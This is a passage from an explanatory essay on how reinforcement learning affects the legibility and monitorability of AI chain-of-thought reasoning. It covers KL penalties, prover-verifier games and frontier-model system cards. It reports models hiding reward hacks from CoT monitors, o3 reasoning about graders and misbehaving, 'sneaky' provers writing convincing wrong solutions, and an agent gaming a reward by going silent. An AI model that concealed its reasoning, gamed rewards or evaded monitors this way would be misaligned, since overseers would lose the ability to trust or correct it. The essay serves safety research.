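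OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes training more favorably, as effectively a search for the chains of thought that are most useful for getting a high reward. In the loan experiment, training fell well short of finding them because useless text wasn't penalized. A length penalty would remove some of that text, but it would also favor dense shorthand, which may be harder to read than padding.

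Vestigial reasoning partly supports both sides of the dispute. It explains how a lot of o3's odd text could serve no purpose, as the critics believe, but it also describes a kind of drift that needs no special cause and happens when nothing stops it. It doesn't explain every odd word, since "watchers" had a fairly consistent function in o3's reasoning, even if it wasn't the usual one.

### An experiment that could settle it

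Comparing finished models from different companies can't show which view is right, because too much else differs. A better test would be to train several copies of the same starting model with the same outcome reward, and add a reward for legibility to only some of them. The test should then be repeated with other starting models, including one that already reasons in clear English and one that has been trained on text like o3's.

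| Condition | If drift is the default | If the starting model matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Clear starting model, outcome reward only | Meanings shift, and shift further in longer runs | The text stays about as clear as it was |
| Several starting models, outcome reward only | All of them drift | Some drift and others don't |
| Clear starting model, legibility reward added | The added reward prevents most of the drift | The added reward makes little difference |

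People would have to judge meaning as well as readability, since "the scoreboard may penalize this" is perfectly readable. The researchers should also paraphrase the odd passages and let the model continue. If its accuracy holds up, it didn't need the exact wording. Jozdien's paper reports that paraphrasing illegible sections sometimes restored performance, which suggests that good reasoning doesn't depend on the strange wording. Finally, they should repeat each run. If copies of one starting model keep arriving at the same odd words, those words are probably useful or came from the starting model, but if the words differ from copy to copy, chance is the better explanation.

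Parts of this experiment have been done. DeepSeek compared training with and without a language reward, which is the right design, and the result slightly favors Schoen. But it measured only which language the words came from. Sullivan and Koller found that separate runs from the same starting model developed different habits, which is easier to explain if the habits arise by chance than if they arise because they are useful. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier results as inconsistent. In some experiments models learned to obscure their reasoning, while in others the reasoning stayed legible even under pressure from reinforcement learning.

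On current evidence, some shift in meaning seems likely when nothing opposes it, but o3 is a poor guide to how large the shift will be. The critics have shown that much of o3's strangeness is avoidable, but not that words would keep their meanings through a long training run with outcome reward alone, even from a good starting model.

### Readable text that reveals less

Even if a developer keeps the language clear, it may not show a person what the model is doing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a comparison from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that put direct pressure on the chain of thought, Google looked at reward hacks, in which the model gets the reward without properly doing the task. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Solution features associated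 with hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison suggests that some ways of controlling the chain of thought make it a worse record of what the model is doing. It doesn't test default drift, because Google measured disclosure rather than legibility.

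GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, apparently without such pressure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the drop in monitorability to shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra more often writes almost nothing, and it often leaves out evidence that a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, most of the gap between Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared.

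In some tests, a gap remained between the stated reasoning and what influenced the answer, even in long chains of thought. One test added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Such reasoning can be clear, medically sensible and very much like a doctor's, yet still not show what influenced the answer.

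The UK AI Security Institute tested the readability of Astra's text and found it more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, with more unclear phrases, though the reasoning was generally understandable. The institute also tested how well the models solved mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can solve such long problems without written reasoning has much less need to write its reasoning down.

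OpenAI is "fairly confident" that its training put no significant direct pressure on how Astra's chain of thought would look to graders. If so, both sides of the dispute can cite the model. Its chain of thought became more compressed and its phrases less clear, as Schoen would expect, but people could still generally understand it after what was presumably a great deal of reinforcement learning. We also can't infer from the absence of direct grading what reasoning Astra copied before reinforcement learning began, which is what 1a3orn considers most important.

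Astra is also much better than earlier models at following instructions about its own chain of thought. In one test, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told the model to think about something else. Astra described a quiet, sunlit room in readable sentences that had nothing to do with the question, then gave the right answer.

A model's reasoning can become less revealing without its behavior getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But when Astra's reasoning reveals less, more of the evidence for its safety has to come from its behavior in tests.

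The difference between legibility and ease of monitoring is even clearer in Gemini 4 Argon, whose text Google DeepMind finds legible but harder to monitor than before. Davies and Bearman also quote the company's judgment that the text is "free of spontaneous obfuscation", and add that Argon has no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro when their chains of thought are equally long. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro already had more such control than any other current model, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

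The same uncertainty applies to o3's better behavior after safety training. In the log test, the version from late in the capability stage reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released model, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing about the graders. While it still wrote about watchers and scoreboards, they could at least tell from careful reading that it was reasoning about the graders.

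## Holding the model near its starting point

To stop a model's words from drifting as o3's did, developers can penalize the drift directly. They keep a frozen copy of the imitator from before reward training and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's text departs from what the copy would have written. This is the most common compromise between imitation and outcome reward, and DeepSeek's GRPO includes a version of it.

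### The price of an odd chain of thought

Training with the penalty looks for the model that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ imitator)

The penalty uses reverse KL, as on-policy distillation does, and β is the price of one nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible model by setting the derivative with respect to each text's probability to zero. The new log probability of a text is then its old one plus reward/β, plus a constant that is the same for every text. Therefore

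new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the task is to write a program, and the reward is the share of tests that it passes. With probability 0.999 the imitator reasons in an ordinary way, and its program passes half the tests. With probability 0.001 it writes an odd chain of thought full of private abbreviations, and its program passes them all. At a β of 0.2, the formula multiplies the odd chain's probability by exp(1/0.2), or 148, and the ordinary chain's by exp(0.5/0.2), or 12. That isn't enough to overcome a disadvantage of 999 to 1, but a lower β is:

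| β | Probability of the odd chain | Average reward | KL from the imitator (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.98 | 6.4 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 6.9 |

The change is abrupt, but the divergence from the imitator is small. Even if the model ends up producing only the odd chain, it diverges by just ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is about 0.007 per token over a 1,000-token chain of thought. The software agents that learned by DAgger still differed from their teacher by about 0.10 per token, so a developer who watched only the per-token average would notice nothing unusual.

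The formula is also reassuring because two texts with the same reward keep their relative odds. If the imitator reaches the right answer in plain English fifty times as often as in a mixture of languages, so does the ideal trained model. If the ordinary chains above were completely right half the time, instead of always earning half marks, the odd style could never make up more than 0.2% of chains, whatever the value of β, because the correct ordinary chains would get the same boost. Odd reasoning takes over only where ordinary reasoning can't earn as much reward or very rarely does, which mostly means on hard problems. Sullivan and Koller likewise found drift mainly on tasks that were new to the model.

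The penalty also doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a penalty on the whole model always leaves it somewhat less accurate than it could be. But on a problem that the imitator solves 16% of the time, the trained model can reach 97% under the formula with a β of 0.2, and with a β of 0.05 its failures are too rare to matter. The loss is serious on problems that the imitator almost never solves. If the imitator succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a β of 0.2 limits the trained model to 13%.

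In practice, the penalty is often weaker than the formula suggests. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that the usual implementation of GRPO doesn't follow the true gradient of the reverse KL divergence. The true penalty pushes back harder the further a text's probability has risen, while GRPO's push levels off at β. If we rework the example with the weaker push, treating each chain of thought as a single choice, then at a β of 0.2 the odd chain reaches about 60% instead of 1%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction for this error.

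### On-policy training tends to stay close anyway

A model may not need much of a penalty if on-policy training already keeps it near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained many versions, some to copy supplied answers and others with GRPO, using a reward for success and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on unrelated skills, such as common sense and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. The reward-trained models improved at the new task while their other scores stayed almost the same. The models trained to copy answers lost other skills as they improved, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

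To find out why, the researchers built a much smaller task, in which a network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit that was also even or also odd, so there were many ways to solve the task perfectly. They measured how much the network forgot about recognizing clothes, which it had learned earlier. The KL divergence between the old and new networks on the digits predicted this forgetting almost perfectly (R² = 0.96). Changes in the network's internal numbers predicted it much less well. In the language models, the fit with KL divergence was weaker (R² = 0.71).

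They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they used the model's own text, and two used text from elsewhere. One method in each pair learned from wrong answers as well as right ones, which made little difference. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the others with much less KL divergence.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with a fact about sampling. If you keep only a model's right answers, the resulting distribution is closer to the original model, in reverse KL, than any other that is always right. They prove that under idealized conditions, outcome reward leads to the closest always-right model that the network can represent. If an imitator solves the hall problem half the time, the closest such model is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, away. Its chains of thought are the ones the imitator writes when it answers 126 dollars.

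Real training may not reach that point exactly. With ordinary gradient steps on a simple list of possible texts, the more probable of two equally good texts gains probability faster. This makes the reasoning less varied, but it favors the imitator's most common habits over its odd ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a result more favorable to variety. In its simplified setting, reward strengthens every strategy that works, while copying strengthens only those the teacher demonstrates.

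Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model, either by GRPO or by copying a 70-billion-parameter Llama, to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or play Countdown. The table shows results for the two larger models, in percentage points. "Loss" is the average fall in score on the other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement.

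| Model and new task | Copying: gain | Copying: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

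The KL penalty doesn't explain the difference, because a β of 0.05 and a β of zero gave similar results, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Training on text from the original model wasn't enough to prevent forgetting. Models trained to imitate their own correct answers still forgot a lot if they generated all the answers before training began, but little or nothing if they generated a new batch at the start of each pass.

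### Why the reward is the likelier cause of drift

Using outcome reward is a separate choice from training on the model's own text. In Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods, on-policy distillation and outcome reward differ only in how they weight each step.

If every text got the same score, training would push up each text in proportion to how often the model already writes it, and these pushes would cancel on average. So only differences in score can pull the model in any direction, apart from chance effects like the spread of a stray word such as "marinade". If long training with outcome reward produces strange reasoning, we should suspect that the reward favored it, or that nothing opposed a random drift, before we blame on-policy training.

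Later work complicates the claim that on-policy training is what prevents forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran several of the comparisons with smaller training steps and smaller batches for the models trained by copying. On tool use, these gentler settings lowered performance on the new task by about 1 percentage point but left performance on the old tasks 9 points higher. They also repeated the general-knowledge experiment with Llama, the worst case of forgetting in the table above. With gentler settings, copying matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

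This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account, which ties forgetting to how far training moves a model from its starting point. In their digit task, a network that copied the set of correct labels closest to its starting outputs forgot even less than one trained by reward. So on-policy training seems to be a convenient way to stay close, though not the only one.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is less certain. Chen and colleagues report that it doesn't always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that on one set of questions, models that moved further from their starting point often forgot less, although it had only six results for each pairing of model and task.

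In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a bigger problem with relying on a penalty. They trained models that handle both images and text on five reasoning tasks in turn, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Training by reward caused serious forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty slowed learning without preventing the forgetting. They argue that this happens because the penalty applies only to problems from the current task, so a model learning to read charts isn't penalized for changes in how it navigates. By the same logic, a penalty measured on mathematics problems does little to keep the model's reasoning humanlike when someone asks it for medical advice.

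### Small steps add up

*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* tell us little about o3, because they mostly measured whether models still answered other tests correctly. A model could pass those tests even if it had started using "scoreboard" to mean a grader. The training was also short. Chen and colleagues' models made two passes over their data, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps.

In a long run, each update stays close to the latest model, which may already be far from the imitator. Developers sometimes make the penalty work the same way by replacing its frozen copy with the current model at intervals, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. In the programming example, suppose β is 0.2 and each stage of training reaches its best possible model before the developers replace the copy. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/0.2), so four stages have the same effect as one stage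 with a β of 0.05. The odd chain's probability rises from 0.1% to 1.2%, 13%, 64% and finally 96%. No stage moves the model more than about 0.7 nats from its frozen copy, but the final model is 6.4 nats from the imitator.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a simple form of reward training can stall if the copy stays fixed, even if the starting model often writes the best answer. The model can get close to the highest reward only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty also lets the best answer become extremely rare while the average reward is still rising. Training may then take exponentially long to recover that answer. Replacing the copy allows a strong penalty at every stage and still lets the model move as far as the reward requires. This suits a developer seeking accuracy, but it removes the tie to human text.

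Other evidence suggests that the late part of training matters. *ARMOR* (2026) addresses a late stage in which the training reward keeps rising while accuracy on held-out problems collapses. It observes that even with a reverse KL penalty, a model can collapse onto a few high-reward patterns. The spread of o3's odd words over the course of its training is consistent with this.

A penalty may also do little except slow the model's drift from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models trained on an imperfect reward and tracked their quality with a better measure. At any given KL divergence from the starting model, quality was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. The paper notes that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

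### When the starting point is only a guess about people

So far we have treated the imitator as if it were the person. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues examine what happens when it is only a prediction of the person. Suppose someone never takes a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence from person to imitator is then 0.005 nats. A trained model that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the model sometimes does what the person never does. Imitation training brings the imitator close to the person in one direction of KL, and the penalty keeps the model close to the imitator, but together they don't guarantee that the model is close to the person.

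Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis about people that a computer program could express, giving more weight to shorter programs. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is a second in which they behave that way until a particular event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Both predict the imitator's data equally well, so the data can't change their relative weights. The second has less weight only because its program is longer, since it must also describe the event and the goal.

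When the event happens, a reward-seeking agent can start to act as the second hypothesis predicts. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most about 0.69 nats for each extra bit in the program, however long the agent runs. If the extra description takes 100 bits, the total is at most about 69 nats. The theorem implies that whenever something simple and unprecedented happens, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward with a small total KL divergence from the imitator, however safe the people the imitator learned from were.

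More data helps extremely slowly. It includes some simple events that had never happened before, but the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument about ideal imitators on a real one, Mixtral, an open language model that had learned only to predict text. In each simulated conversation, Mixtral wrote a student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The agent's reward depended on how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. The agent's text could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by at most 10 nats over a whole 256-token conversation, or 20 nats in other runs.

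The agent learned to say nothing. Mixtral's student then fell silent too, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which gave the agent a steady reward of 0.5. The first few silences used up most of the KL budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. An agent with a 20-nat budget could also switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and therefore more reward. Another language model judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

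A limit of ten nats lets the agent always do something that Mixtral does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after a remark like "I didn't want to bother you." If they're right, the agent diverged further from people than the ten nats it was allowed to diverge from Mixtral. The experiment shows that a trained agent can find and exploit a strange behavior in a real imitator while diverging from it by only a few nats. It doesn't test the theorem's claim that near-optimal behavior is usually simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

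They set a hard limit because an ordinary penalty was difficult to tune. If β was low, the penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a good strategy, and if β was high, the agent never learned much. We would expect this from the abrupt change in the programming example.

A chain of thought could slip into private shorthand in the same way. The first few abbreviations would incur a large penalty, but after half a page of them the imitator would predict more, so the penalty for later ones would be smaller.

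Unfortunately, correcting errors requires a similar total divergence from the starting model. An imitator that slips at 1% of its steps gets through 1,000 steps without a slip about once in 23,000 attempts, so a model that never slips in 1,000 steps is at least 10 nats away. A limit on total divergence that allows error-free reasoning therefore also allows the silent teacher. Avoiding slips adds about 0.01 nats at every step, while adopting the strange habit adds several nats at a few tokens, so a limit on each step might separate them better. But it might also block a rare but useful recheck at 19.75 seats, and a slow shift in meaning could still stay below it.

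### A more cautious reference

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty against a different imitator, the cautious one that requests human help when its candidate models disagree. If two equally weighted candidates give silence probabilities of 5% and 0.01%, an ordinary imitator averages them to 2.5%, so a silent turn adds 3.7 nats to an agent's penalty. The cautious imitator uses the lower probability, so the same turn adds 9.2 nats. If a third serious candidate gives silence zero probability, the penalty is infinite, and no finite limit on it allows silence.

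Cohen and colleagues sum up the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do." If the true model of the person is among the serious candidates, the cautious imitator's probabilities are never higher than the person's, so an agent's divergence from the cautious imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, which the ordinary penalty doesn't guarantee.

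When the candidates disagree a lot, the rule may leave the agent no permitted action, so it has to stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues also expect any such limit to hold back a system that could otherwise reason much better than people, and they offer their scheme as a way to get "decently-superhuman performance" without a catastrophe. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator well for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on comparing several networks where a disaster is possible.

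Even if the starting model imitated people perfectly, an agent allowed to diverge from it by 10 nats could still regularly do something that only one person in 22,000 would do.

### Current training recipes

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model. Many published recipes for reasoning models have since dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, removed it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought can move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction "is not necessary". That's a fair argument if only accuracy matters, but without the penalty, training loses its tie to human text when the model is moving furthest from its starting point.

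*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, calls dropping the penalty "common practice" and reports that this caused neither instability nor over-optimization. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, omits the penalty because the project's two graphics processors couldn't hold both the model and the frozen copy.

DeepSeek-V3.2 still uses the penalty, but its developers vary the strength by subject and found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Huang and colleagues see little agreement among the developers of leading open models on basic choices such as what to maximize.

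For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten of them into one model. The distillation minimizes a reverse KL divergence, but this keeps the model near the reward-trained specialists rather than near an imitator of people.

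## Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

A KL penalty doesn't distinguish between good and bad departures from the imitator. It penalizes rechecking a result of 19.75 seats as much as an equally improbable lapse into private shorthand, although a reader would welcome the recheck and object to the shorthand. Developers can instead reward the kind of reasoning a reader would approve of. Some keep the reward for right answers and also reward or penalize features of the text, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for staying in one language. Others replace the reward for right answers with an overseer's judgment of each step.

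### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school word problems with an outcome reward. The model had already been trained on mathematical texts that included human proofs, and a small KL penalty discouraged it from moving far from that starting point. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

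OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, a much smaller model that estimates whether a solution is right. Each round goes like this:

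1. The researchers collect solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. They train the verifier to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning, telling it each time to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
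3. They add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the next verifier's training data, and start both models again from their original weights.

The reward that worked best starts from the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its group. If this difference is positive, the prover earns it when the solution suits the role and loses it when the solution doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the hall problem:

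| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, ends in 126 dollars | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Cryptic, ends in 126 dollars | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Plausible, ends in 120 dollars | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Muddled, ends in 120 dollars | −3 | −1 | −1 |

An outcome reward would have given the cryptic solution full credit. Here it gets no more than a wrong solution does, so the helpful prover has to write in a way that a weak reader can check.

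Training went worse when Kirchner and colleagues put correctness first and used the verifier's score only to rank solutions that suited the role. They suspect that the two roles settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. When they rewarded persuasion alone, people became no better at judging the solutions.

The verifier's size also matters. Verifiers worked well with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Smaller ones made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Poor settings may explain some of this, but the researchers also suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

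After several rounds, the helpful prover's solutions were right much more often than the starting model's, and people could judge them just as well. In a pilot study, which the researchers say had design flaws, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. So solutions that convince a small model seem to convince people too, even when they're wrong.

### What checkable solutions cost

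The game improved accuracy by about half as much as outcome reward alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of 60% and 80% respectively, a gap known as the "legibility tax".

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write readable solutions, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to prove it. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result as a readable proof. Kim and Lee tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama. They trained a solver only to get right answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and it lost reward if it made a wrong answer convincing.

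| Model | School problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver, right answers only | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax apparently disappears, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the prover in the ordinary game couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score. They also didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

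Adding a translator does not keep the solver's own reasoning humanlike, because the solver's chain of thought is still trained only on an outcome reward and can drift as far as that reward allows. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the solver's answer, so a solver could reach 126 dollars through a page of private abbreviations and the translator could supply a textbook derivation. A reader could confirm the answer but would learn nothing about how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues say explicitly that their notion of legibility concerns whether a solution is correct, regardless of how the prover reasoned.

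### Rewarding a model for being unreadable

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests that deliberately training a model to reason unreadably is harder than one might expect, even though outcome reward can make text unreadable by accident. The experimenter used GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems and rewarded both right answers and reasoning that didn't look like ordinary mathematics or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how unreadable each chain of thought was, from 0 to 1. The longest runs lasted about 4,000 steps and produced roughly a billion tokens.

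The model easily fooled a simple version of the rater. In one run it wrote a long block of gibberish followed by a normal solution. In another it solved the problem in plain mathematics and then repeated the last line until it ran out of space.

A stricter rater picked out the lines that looked most like mathematics and judged those. The model then wrote much the same gibberish for every problem, and its accuracy stayed far below what it could reach with even very short readable reasoning. This was still true after ten times the training it had needed to fool the simple rater.

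The reward for correctly formatted text in that run was 0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness). A readable right answer earned 0.5, pure gibberish with a wrong answer earned 1.5, and pure gibberish that led to a right answer earned 2.5. The model learned to write gibberish with wrong answers and kept doing so. Reward can only strengthen text that a model sometimes writes, and a model that learned from human text almost never writes a private notation that helps it solve equations.

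This result fits the view of o3's critics that pressure for right answers needn't produce an efficient new language. But the model was small and weak, the experimenter tried few settings, and a larger model might find intermediate steps toward a useful new language. The result is also weak evidence about words that spread without being useful. The solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' work became unintelligible even though nothing rewarded unintelligibility, though perhaps the unintelligible parts contributed nothing to the answers.

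### Grading what the thoughts say

The training pressure discussed so far applies to the form of the text. A developer who reads a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought may also want to penalize the plan. Baker and colleagues found that a little of this pressure made a model more capable without making it cheat more, but with too much, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Google later saw something similar in its small training run with direct pressure on the chain of thought.

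A model can avoid such a penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If cheating still earns the task reward, leaving out the sentence that reveals it is the easier change.

Hiding the chain of thought from the grader doesn't fully solve the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways a reward for the final output alone can still shape the reasoning. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalize this to its reasoning. And because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces that reasoning. The paper proposes a countermeasure for each.

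*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that a chain of thought can also become less revealing when the reward doesn't match what the developers want. Such a mismatch is usual when tasks are less clearly defined than arithmetic, so the chain of thought may reveal less even if developers never train it directly.

Two other papers from 2026 try to apply pressure without this harm. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that obfuscation under pressure "need not be inevitable" and proposes rewarding reasoning for being informative about the output. The quantity is I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the reasoning Z tells a reader about the output O if the reader already knows the problem X. Let Y be the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats. Then

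I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The monitor needs the first term on the right, but the reward increases with the sum. Reasoning that carried three bits about a program, one of them about cheating, could come to carry four bits, none of them about cheating, and the reward would go up. The paper rules this out by assuming that training never removes information about the output. That's a large assumption, since Baker and colleagues' model learned to remove information, although under a different reward.

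Still, a reward for informative reasoning seems safer than a penalty on bad thoughts, because the model can't earn the reward by writing nothing. Yu and colleagues' success with directly rewarding useful reasoning supports this.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains a model using both a check of the answer and a fixed monitor's judgment of the reasoning, then tests the model with three other monitors not used in training. Any study of this kind needs such a test, because the training monitor's scores will rise whether the reasoning has become clearer or the model has only learned what that monitor scores highly.

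### What pressure Claude's reasoning received

In the dispute about o3, Schoen suggested that Claude's clear English may come from training on the chain of thought. Anthropic's documents confirm some such training, much of it accidental.

In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it generally doesn't train models in ways that directly reward reasoning for looking a particular way. It lists two exceptions to its rule against training on monitors that read the chain of thought. First, it filtered some of the transcripts that Mythos Preview learned to copy, and the filters could read the reasoning. Second, a technical error let the code that computed rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected only tasks on graphical computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected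 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two further incidents. Claude Opus 4's reasoning reached the graders, apparently after a misunderstanding about whether to avoid this. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of the inputs contained a chain of thought, a random sample of 100 would include none of them only about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. To find that one, Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought in many samples and seeing whether the reward changes.

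None of this shows whether the pressure made Claude's reasoning readable. In some of the affected episodes, the grader was a preference model, a network that predicts which text people prefer. Such a grader could plausibly favor fluent, pleasant reasoning, but other graders may have ignored the extra text. Anthropic published no comparison with a model trained without the error, and says it doesn't know whether the effect on Mythos Preview's reasoning was significant.

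Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents aren't the main reason. He thinks the models don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their final text, so training on the final text also affects the reasoning. The example reasoning that a model copies before reinforcement learning may also teach it to leave out parts of its own. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, and neither effect would show up in a count of affected episodes.

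Anthropic has evidence against a hidden code. When it replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well, so it wasn't relying on the exact wording. Anthropic is less confident that the text is complete, and says that no leading model can be trusted to give a full account of its reasoning. But it claims that if the text leaves out a subject, the model probably isn't reasoning about that subject in many successive steps, because it would need the text to do so.

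Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret, with more jargon. So whatever kept earlier Claude models' reasoning clear did not fully preserve that clarity in Mythos 5.

### Feedback on each step

All these schemes reward the final result and try to limit its effect on the text. The alternative is to reward the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared the two kinds of reward and measured wrong answers separately from wrong reasoning (trace error). If a solution to the hall problem contains 12 × 17 = 194 but then continues from 204 without noting the correction, it has the right answer and a trace error.

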